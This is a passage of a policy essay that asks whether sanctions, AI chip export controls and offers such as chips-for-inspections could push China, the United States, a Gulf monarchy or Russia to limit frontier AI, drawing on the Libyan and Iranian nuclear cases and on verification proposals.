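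Nicholas Miller of Brown University set out to explain why nearly a dozen countries started work on a bomb between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. He tested the argument using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which both began programmes and gave them up under American pressure.

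Work on sanctions in general points the same way. Nooruddin (2002) statistically modeled both whether a government imposes sanctions and whether they succeed, and found that the unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to work. Stubborn targets would produce this pattern, because they ignore the threat of sanctions and still don't give in once sanctions are imposed.

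The fall in new nuclear programmes could have other causes. In the same decades, more countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, supplier states tightened their export controls, and the Soviet Union restrained some of its own customers. But Miller found a more specific pattern, in which countries dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy was in place. American protection could explain part of this restraint, because a protected country has less need of a bomb, but not all of it, since South Korea and Taiwan had American support and started programmes anyway.

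Miller adds in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that the threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. His examples are Taiwan and Pakistan, though Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Neither Libya nor Iran fitted this description by the time they made their deals. The United States had cut most of its trade with both and protected neither, so it had to threaten their dealings with other countries or offer to restore what they had lost. Libya and Iran belong to the minority of states that sanctions had failed to deter, and a state with more to lose might give way sooner or never start a programme.

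In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller warned that the threat of sanctions deters a government only if it believes that restraint will spare it from them. He argued that American conduct towards Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran had weakened that belief. All four were adversaries, however. A country that depends on American trade and protection may learn less from their treatment than from its own, because it stands to lose benefits that it already receives.

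## Would sanctions put enough pressure on a state building frontier AI?

Most of the governments that American sanctions deterred from seeking nuclear weapons relied on the United States for trade or protection. The two leading builders of frontier AI are the United States and China, which relies much less on American trade or protection.

If a group of states agreed to limit frontier AI and one state stayed out and kept building, the pressure the others could apply would depend on which state it was. China and the United States have the leading AI companies, the two largest economies and nuclear weapons. A Gulf monarchy such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can afford large data centres but has to import the chips for them. Russia has nuclear weapons and is already under heavy sanctions. The table roughly assesses each state on five of the conditions that may have helped with Libya and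 Iran, and adds the likely effect of cutting off AI chips.

| | China or the United States | A Gulf monarchy | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders hurt its economy? | Yes, at great cost to themselves | Yes, badly | Not much more than they already have |
| Could a coalition form? | Unlikely, because the target would be one of the strongest enforcers | Yes | Only with China in it |
| Could it give up the programme at a bearable cost? | Probably not, unless its rival stopped too | Probably | Perhaps |
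| Does a domestic group gain from restraint? | Yes, but it does not decide policy | Few people, though the ruler can decide alone | Little sign of one |
| Would a threat of force be believable? | No | Yes, but losing American protection would be a worse threat | No |
| What would chip denial do? | Delay China by months, perhaps a year; hardly affect the United States | Stop the programme from growing | Keep it far behind, unless China supplied it |

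### Economic pressure and chip denial

Libya and Iran were unusually vulnerable to sanctions. Each depended on selling oil, so the enforcing states could concentrate on a few ports, insurers and banks. Most Gulf monarchies have the same weakness. They also have large savings to help them withstand sanctions, and losing their oil would hurt the countries that buy it, as happened when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. But Gulf monarchies depend on American forces for their defence. In that respect they resemble South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up nuclear programmes under American pressure, more than Qaddafi's Libya.

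China sells almost every kind of manufactured good to almost every country. Sanctions as damaging to its exports as those on Iran's oil would also stop factories in the countries that imposed them. China can also retaliate. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* predicts that fear of Chinese retaliation will help keep Washington from fully committing even to strict chip controls, which are much milder than a trade embargo.

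Economic sanctions on the United States are even harder to imagine, because no other government controls a currency that foreign banks need as much as they need the dollar.

The enforcing states have already used much of their economic power against Russia. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze its central bank's reserves and cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT, but Russia went on fighting for years. Those sanctions would put pressure on Russia over AI only if the governments that imposed them were willing to lift some of them in return for limits on AI, regardless of what happened in Ukraine.

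Economic sanctions make a government poorer in the hope that it will decide to stop its AI programme. Denying it chips can slow the programme even if the government remains defiant, because the work requires them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American export controls are about advanced AI and only incidentally about semiconductors.

Exporters of nuclear equipment tried similar controls, and A. Q. Khan evaded them. AI chips should be easier to control at the source. Each of the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Controlling chips after the sale is harder, because traders ship them in huge numbers for ordinary business and a chip bound for a forbidden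 training run looks like any other.

A state that cannot buy chips can also rent them. Until recently a Chinese company could train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. A rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS 2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it rents out more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the power of about 750 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.

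As written, the rule is hard to avoid. It classifies a company by the location of its ultimate parent, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so a Chinese firm can't escape it through a subsidiary in Singapore. It can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if the owner starts renting them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The UAE faces its own licence requirement, though Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for deals that involve only organisations Washington has approved in advance. The United States can therefore already decide who in the UAE gets advanced American chips.

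China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag may grow to nine months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, put China's computing power at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The think tank expected the figure to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent coming from American-designed chips. Nvidia's share of Chinese AI-chip sales fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's was 28 per cent, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share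 falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). No Chinese company can yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

China's need for American chips is clearest in its most advanced AI work. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese companies had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. China can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. ChinaTalk itself estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models.

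Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The investigative group C4ADS traced some of the routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia and an importer that bought $4.6 billion of chips.

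The Institute for Progress estimates that if these routes were closed, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. But a large gap in chips produces a much smaller gap in what the models can do. Even a 16-fold gap has left China only about half a year behind, partly because Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique known as distillation.

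### Would the strongest enforcers join?

The sanctions on Iran needed the cooperation of American banks and European insurers, and at least the tolerance of Russia and China. Sanctions on a state building frontier AI would need the cooperation of the countries that make chips and chipmaking tools, most of them American allies, and of the countries that host large data centres.

The United States could apply most of the pressure on a Gulf monarchy by itself. The outcome of sanctions on Russia would probably depend on whether China supplied it with chips, because Russia makes no advanced AI chips and China is the most likely alternative to American suppliers. China has few to spare at present, but Russia would not need many to build a more powerful AI system than it has now.

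If China were the target, the coalition would lose its second most important member, and Russia would have little reason to join. A coalition against the United States would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to withhold chips, memory and chipmaking machines from their main protector. They could do serious damage, but it is hard to see why they would take the risk.

The leading powers could, in principle, agree on limits first and then enforce them on everyone else. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China, which would then press others to sign. Finke expects that the great powers would face few material penalties for cheating on such an agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Those incentives are weaker than any that held Iran to its limits.

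Nuclear diplomacy followed a similar order. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. China would see an AI agreement that froze the American lead much as the Soviet Union saw the 1946 plan.

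Fear of US penalties can make some companies comply even when their governments have not agreed to the restrictions, as it did with European companies after 2018. Oracle cancelled a reported plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. After the November rule, the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to some Chinese customers, according to a press report cited by ChinaTalk. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which would put pressure on governments as well as companies.

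The state enforcing sanctions may be less united than its rules suggest. Rhodium Group mentions reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department. Commerce put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in late November. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce its new rule consistently. Companies that wanted to sell to Libya or Iran had little influence by the time sanctions reached their peak, whereas Nvidia makes the product the American government wants to withhold.

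### What is an AI programme worth to its owner?

In the opening example, the target's nuclear programme was worth 6 to it, and it gave way when pressure, (p − q)C = 0.4 × 10 = 4, and an offer, rI = 3, together came to 7. If an AI programme is worth 20 to the target, the same package is 13 short. A certain threat and a perfect assurance would raise (p − q)C only to 10, so the target would still want an offer worth more than 10. With the probabilities and the offer unchanged, the punishment would have to exceed 42.5, over four times the original 10.

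The figure of 20 is invented, but there are reasons to think that a leading power would value frontier AI far more than Libya or Iran valued a bomb. A nuclear weapon can deter an attack and bring prestige but produces no income, whereas AI has uses across the economy as well as in war. Finke assumes that the states negotiating an agreement would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time.

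Frontier AI is worth even more to a state if a lead in it can be made permanent. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over what would happen if AI systems could build their successors without human help, which they cannot yet do. One camp, which includes the American company Anthropic, thinks the leader might then gain a decisive advantage. Another, associated with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees it as another step in ordinary progress. A government that agreed with Anthropic might see stopping development as surrendering to its rivals.

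China's conduct suggests that it values its AI programme highly, or at least values not depending on America for it. It has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington lets it buy, to make its companies use domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Few governments would accept a shortage of computing power for the sake of an industry they expected to give up. Current revenue suggests a lower value, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But revenue may understate the programme's value to China, because governments also fund programmes for what they hope they will become, as Qaddafi did.

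The strongest case that a state would place a lower value on frontier AI is that the technology may endanger the country that builds it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that on the present course humanity will probably lose control of systems much more capable than people. A government that believed this would see that giving up frontier AI also removed a danger. Finke points out that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept international inspectors, then an unprecedented intrusion, and expects states to accept more limits on their sovereignty if they believe more strongly that AI is dangerous.

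A small change in a government's estimate of the danger can have a large effect. Suppose a programme is worth 20 to the government if all goes well and −100 if there is a catastrophe. If the government sees no danger, V is 20. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at one in eight, V falls to 20 × 7/8 − 100 × 1/8 = 5, so the package worth 7 is enough.

This holds only if stopping removes the danger. If China stops and the United States continues, China may suffer the same catastrophe and lose its share of the benefits. The danger then gives China little reason to stop, and V goes back towards 20. The same reasoning applies to the United States. Rhodium Group explains that, on Anthropic's view, AI is dangerous enough for the United States to slow down, but the country can safely do so only if China slows down too. So for each of the two leading powers, V depends heavily on what the other does,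 which was much less true of Libya's or Iran's nuclear programme.

A narrower demand would also lower V, as it did for Iran. For example, an agreement might limit only the computing power used to train one system. Finke notes that AI would still improve under such a limit, through better data and methods. That would make the limit easier to accept but less effective at slowing AI progress.

For now, it seems more likely that China and the United States value their frontier AI programmes highly, because both act as if they do and neither has much reason to expect the other to stop. A Gulf monarchy would lose much less by giving up training its own frontier systems, since it could still buy AI services from abroad. Russia is harder to judge because it has less to give up, but its government may care about military uses and about not depending on China.

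### Who would gain from restraint?

In Libya and Iran, people who wanted foreign trade could argue that the nuclear programme was blocking it. Chinese technology companies cannot make quite the same argument, because they want foreign chips for the AI programme itself. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that the company's model training will slow. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other small companies are in more trouble, since they are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors. They would gain if Washington lifted its chip controls, but a limit on frontier training could put them out of business.

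The large companies could accept a limit on training more easily. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, can keep selling advertising without the world's best model, so it might accept such a limit if it could buy chips for everything else, though its support would be lukewarm.

Chip denial also creates a group that benefits from continued hostility. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 per cent. If the controls ended, Huawei would again face Nvidia, its main competitor. Solingen warns of a similar effect, in which sanctions can strengthen protected industries.

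In the United States the people who favour restraint are easier to find. According to Rhodium Group, the Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026 amid a growing backlash against new AI data centres. Anthropic also wants a limit on the speed of development. These groups can press for limits without foreign help, and foreign sanctions could make them look disloyal. Gulf rulers can overrule almost anyone at home, but their state funds invest in AI, so restraint would mean giving up their own project.

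### Would a threat of force be believable?

Washington threatened Libya and Iran with force. If enforcing states made the same threat against China, Russia or the United States, it would persuade few governments, because they would all know that these three countries can answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

Some strategists think threats short of war could work. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name that recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each power could sabotage the other's most important AI projects, so neither would dare to race for dominance. Because sabotage would damage computers rather than cities, the threat might be easier to believe than a threat of war.

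AI projects are easy to find. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A site like this would be much easier to strike than Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, which is built inside a mountain.

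But an attacker could destroy the building without destroying the model, because a company can store copies of a trained model elsewhere. Barnett and Scher add that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. They think this balance may exist now, while training needs many thousands of chips in one place, but that it could disappear. They rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage.

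Iran's response to sabotage and air strikes gives little reason to think such attacks would work against an AI programme either. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, suggest instead using the fear of retaliation to protect each power's AI facilities from attack. Among nuclear-armed states this seems at least as plausible as sabotage, and it would leave the programmes running.

A Gulf monarchy could not retaliate on that scale. But the United States would be threatening a country that hosts American forces, and warning that it might withdraw them would be less burdensome and more frightening than sanctions.

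### Would the pressure arrive in time?

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would disarm, more than eleven years after the first UN sanctions against it. Iran agreed to the nuclear deal in July 2015, almost nine years after the UN first sanctioned it. Sanctions could work faster than these figures suggest, because the UN sanctioned Libya over the Lockerbie bombing rather than its weapons, and for years the states enforcing sanctions on Iran demanded more than it would give.

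A fairer measure is the shortest time serious pressure took to produce a concession. The EU oil embargo took full effect in July 2012, and Iran accepted its first limits almost 17 months later. If China stayed as far behind the United States as it is now, and progress continued at its present pace, China would match today's best American models in under seven months. Sanctions that worked as quickly as those on Iran would produce a first concession when China was already about ten months beyond today's frontier.

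The comparison becomes almost meaningless over nine or eleven years. Belfield notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, which it had announced only four years earlier. Another jump of that size is possible by 2030. By the time the sanctions worked, the enforcing states would be bargaining over a very different kind of system from the one that existed when the sanctions began.

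How much a delay matters depends partly on whether self-improving AI would give the leader a decisive advantage, which is disputed. If it would, a concession that came a year late might be worthless, but if its effects spread gradually, late limits could still do some good. Giving up a finished model is harder to verify than giving up a stock of uranium, because nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted. But the model's owner still needs chips to run it on a large scale, so denying it chips would have some effect even after training ends.

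Denying a state chips could give the slower pressure time to work, though estimates of how much time vary. In ChinaTalk's model, by the end of 2028, each 10% of China's rented computing power that the November rule cuts off would delay the country's most advanced computing by a little over a month. Cutting off half would delay it by about half a year, and cutting off all of it by perhaps eleven months.

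Rhodium Group estimates that a broader policy, which would also stop smuggling and end sales of the H200, would raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027 from 6 to 12. Since the Institute for Progress expected China's computing power to almost double in a year, halving it would set China back by roughly a year. That is still less than the 17 months Iran took. Both estimates also measure chips rather than models' abilities, which would probably fall behind by less.

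The delay may not last, because China is building its own supply of chips. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the gap in 2030 is 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows fast. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to provide nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. The Chinese share would rise even without new factories if imports collapsed, so the forecast is less bad for the enforcing states than it sounds. Those states probably have until about 2028 to get results from denial, and economic sanctions would have to begin immediately to add much in that time.

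A Gulf monarchy or Russia has no such industry, so denying them chips could delay either for much longer, if it starts before the chips arrive. Finke considers a country that has just acquired enough chips to match the leading powers but still has to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

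## What could such a state be offered, and would it believe the offer?

Cutting off chips might delay a state's AI programme by some months, but the delay achieves little unless the enforcing states have an offer to make. The bargains with Libya and Iran suggest that the offer should make a limited demand, promise something nobody else can supply, come from leaders who can deliver it, and be carried out in stages.

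An offer over frontier AI could copy much of this. The one large difference is that a state that stopped building frontier AI while others continued would grow weaker every month, whereas the American nuclear arsenal did not become more dangerous to Iran when Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent.

### A ban or a cap?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction. The treaty's main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

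| | Iran's 2015 deal | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Level allowed | Enrichment to 3.67 per cent | Training up to 10²⁴ FLOP; inspectors must approve anything above 10²² |
| Equipment | 5,060 centrifuges enriching, all at one plant | Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site |
| Existing stock | 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | Existing models stay in use, with at most 10²³ FLOP of further training |
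| Research | Limited tests of advanced centrifuges | No research towards more capable general AI |
| Duration | Mostly 10 to 15 years | Until development is safe, possibly decades |

The draft treaty resembles Iran's deal for people who use AI, because they could keep the models they have and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology. It is closer to Libya's surrender for companies that build frontier AI. DeepSeek could not train another model like V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and OpenAI could not train another like GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵.

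The limit is low partly because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than GPT-4 needed. A state that accepted only a cap on training could expect the others to ask for a lower one later. The draft avoids this by also restricting research, but that makes the first demand much larger.

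Belfield would ask for less, allowing a state to keep training frontier models as long as it regulated them to an international standard and let outsiders check. Iran's refusals before 2013 suggest that this demand is more likely to succeed. But it would leave most of the danger in place if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems.

### Models, money and protection

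*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for states to share the benefits of AI. They can provide resources such as chips and data, access to finished models, or money. Governments could make any of these conditional on compliance with safety rules.

Access to models costs the least to provide, but companies already sell much of it. Dennis and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are available in most countries, and warn that a sharing scheme may be redundant if the market already spreads the benefits. An offer of access would therefore have to include models that companies do not sell freely, or protect the target state from losing the access it can buy now.

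The offer also depends on the form of access. If the target uses a model over the internet, the owner can cut it off within hours. If the owner hands over the model itself, the target can keep it whatever happens, but the enforcing states lose their leverage and the target gains a starting point for its own programme. Even online access helps a competitor, since Chinese companies have trained their models on the answers of American ones.

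The state could be offered cash, shares in AI companies or payments from a global fund. None of these would mean much to a rich Gulf monarchy. For China the sum would have to be enormous, and an American president would have to explain to voters why American companies were paying a rival. Shares would be more credible than yearly payments because the state would own them from the start, but the governments that froze Russia's reserves in 2022 could freeze the shares too.

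A review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), adds joint laboratories and trade to the possible offers. In a plan by Trager and others, an international organisation would certify countries that meet AI standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. According to the review, this would be a powerful incentive if the United States and China took part. In the earlier formula, though, it would work mainly as a threat to states that stay out, since joining would mainly spare a state the penalty.

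Much of the writing on benefit sharing is about countries other than those building frontier AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* pairs shared profits and technological help with controls on dangerous capabilities, and is meant for the "Global Majority", roughly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* calls for arrangements that do not leave these countries too reliant on American or Chinese control. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the risks of benefit sharing, because a state that supplies a benefit can threaten to withdraw it. An enforcing state would want that power, and a target that saw this would have one more reason to build its own AI.

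Security is another possible inducement. Scher and colleagues mention it as a benefit for states that join their treaty, but don't say what form it would take. A firmer American defence pledge might be worth more to a Gulf monarchy than anything else the enforcing states could offer. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so they would not give up much for a promise that nobody will invade them. In June 2026 the United States gave Iran a written pledge not to attack, and within three weeks it was bombing Iran again.

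### Chips in return for inspections

The most developed proposal for an inducement is Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. It borrows from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material or equipment to states without IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI and check whether each country enforced them. Countries could import the most advanced AI chips in large numbers only once they passed.

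Advanced chips suit this purpose for two reasons. They make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the agreement would leave nearly all electronics trade alone. They are also hard to stockpile, because a company that stops buying new generations falls behind within a few years. The target state would therefore always have another delivery to lose, and it could judge the enforcing states by whether the last delivery arrived.

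Belfield would build the system in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets an identity number, and a registry follows it from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Suppliers record every transfer, and the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. Auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips.
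4. Members withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

In the third phase, an inspector could estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply. Another control would limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a buyer could not link thousands of them for a frontier training run. A chip could also slow down or stop unless it regularly received permission to run.

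The enforcing states would be rewarding restraint with the equipment a state needs to break its promise, a problem the limit on links addresses. Chips with slow links would be more like reactor fuel, because they could run AI services for hospitals and banks but would be of little use for training a frontier model. Belfield suggests that members could sell these chips to states they would not trust with ordinary ones.

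The permission system is riskier for the buyer. It would let the enforcing states switch off chips they had already delivered, which should make them more willing to sell. But every data centre in the target state would then depend on their goodwill. This raises Pauly's assurance dilemma again, and after Iran's experience with its money in Qatar, a government would have good reason to worry about giving other states that control.

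Belfield discusses three objections to the agreement. It would encourage countries to smuggle chips or make their own. It would divide countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not, which large buyers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent. China might also see it as hostile, though Belfield replies that it would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips. That reply was more persuasive in 2024, when Belfield wrote the paper, than it is now that Washington has offered China the H200 without any such condition. Belfield also expects the agency to begin among American allies without China, so China would be asking its rivals to certify it.

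### What chip deals have bought so far

The United States has traded AI chips for concessions several times. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, which had promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 and the Saudi state-backed Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

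These deals show that a Gulf ruler will distance his country from China to get American chips. They are weaker evidence that he would accept limits on AI, because the published terms restrict who may get the chips but not how powerful a model the buyer may train. The United States also wanted the sales and the investment for itself. If it later decided to ask for limits on AI, it could bargain only with chips it had not yet sold.

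The chip deals with China were also about things other than limits on AI training. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked renewed sales of the H20, one of Nvidia's weaker chips, to an agreement on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The United States got magnets and a promise of money for chips it might have offered in return for limits on training.

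China's decision to block most H200 imports is discouraging for anyone hoping to use chips as an inducement. The H200 would be very useful to Chinese companies, so the benefit, I in the formula, is large. But Washington has repeatedly changed its chip rules, and a government that expects more changes will assign a low value to r, the chance of delivery.

The United States and China exchanged even less in the dialogue on AI announced in September 2026. Neither government offered chips or accepted a limit on training. The dialogue could still give officials a place to explore terms, as Oman did for the Americans and Iranians.

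### The commitment problem

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties. First, a promise made today has to hold after the balance of power has changed. Consequences that restrain Washington now, such as damage to its reputation, may look trivial once it could gain far more by breaking its word. Second, different people may be making the decision by then, or the same people may want different things once they have so much power.

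Iran faced the second difficulty when Trump replaced Obama. It barely faced the first, because the United States was already much stronger than Iran in 2015 and the deal did little to widen the gap.

The earlier formula can show the effect of a widening gap if it uses separate values for the harm from punishment after defiance and after compliance. Suppose a government will be punished with a probability of 0.9 if it defies and 0.2 if it complies. If either punishment does 10 units of harm, the left side is 9 − 2 = 7, which exceeds the programme's value of 6, so the government complies. But a state that has stopped building AI while its rivals continued will be easier to hurt. If punishment after compliance does 20 units of harm, the left side falls to 9 − 4 = 5 and the government refuses, even though it trusts the promise as much as before.

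The target would have to put the chance of betrayal below 0.15 to accept the second bargain, whereas anything below 0.3 was enough for the first.

Public promises can make betrayal less likely, because a leader who breaks them may suffer for it. Patell and Guest doubt that this would work well here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the United States gained from it. Other governments can refuse to deal with a state that cheats, but a state with overwhelming power would need their cooperation less. A better remedy would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. The most ambitious versions depend on technology that does not exist.

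Patell and Guest are more hopeful if the rival doubts that AI can bring such dominance, or expects to catch up in a few years. Even a partial reassurance could then stop it from going to war. But the rival they consider is still free to build its own AI. A target that had agreed to stop could not count on catching up, so it would need more reassurance than they have in mind.

An agreement that bound everyone would remove much of the problem, because the harm from betrayal would stay close to 10 if nobody's AI was advancing. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would accept the same limits as everyone else. Each would have a veto over the treaty's technical body, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the larger training runs. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under the treaty. Accepting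 that loss would also be the best evidence it could give other states that its promise was serious.

Both powers could still cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment can change what states will do when they think their survival is at stake. It argues that cooperation would still last if building superintelligence carries a real risk of war or loss of control, because both powers should then prefer that neither builds it. Each would need only enough assurance that the other sees the risk the same way. This reasoning fails if one government thinks the risk is small.

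*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) looks at what happens if one side restarts the race. The most stable agreement is the one in which the first side to leave gains the least. By this test, inspections alone may be dangerous, because both sides would keep their chips and either could suddenly resume large training runs. Controls built into the chips could help by slowing a restart. A rule that each side may resume as soon as the other does would also help, provided that each side quickly finds out when the other has restarted.

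### Counting chips and watching researchers

Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems of this kind. An older IAEA system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting, which persuaded governments to allow more intrusive checks.

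Baker thinks checking the use of large numbers of AI chips could become about as manageable as checking nuclear plants if engineers first find ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and governments start with a modest system they can expand. The United States and the Soviet Union expanded inspections in a similar way, accepting them for medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

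The draft treaty relies heavily on counting chips. Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and would update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give two weeks' notice. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. A few hidden chips are therefore not enough for a forbidden training run, although a hidden data centre would be.

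Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. A centrifuge in an enrichment plant has one purpose, but a chip can run an existing model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. Inspectors would need to see the training code or have a reliable way to tell the two kinds of work apart. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says that checking chips this way first needs a good deal of research.

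Research is the hardest thing to inspect. Scher cites a study of the improved methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half of which researchers had developed with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half of what the draft treaty would leave unregistered, so a government could count every large data centre in a country and still miss this work. Inspectors faced a similar difficulty in Iran, because computer models of a nuclear explosion leave no traces of uranium.

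Scher lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research or check compliance with them. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and automatic searches of a company's code for forbidden work. One of the most useful would be to review the training code on large registered groups of chips. A secret team might discover a better method on a few machines, but many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so the team would need far more chips to test the method and then use it. If the team tried to borrow registered chips, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method in the code.

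Only some tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could feasibly monitor them. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. This advantage may not last, because if AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project will employ fewer people who could expose it. Scher considers undiscovered data centres the most serious weakness in any such agreement.

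### What each side could take back

Some of Iran's concessions were much easier to reverse than others, and the same would be true of the steps in an AI bargain.

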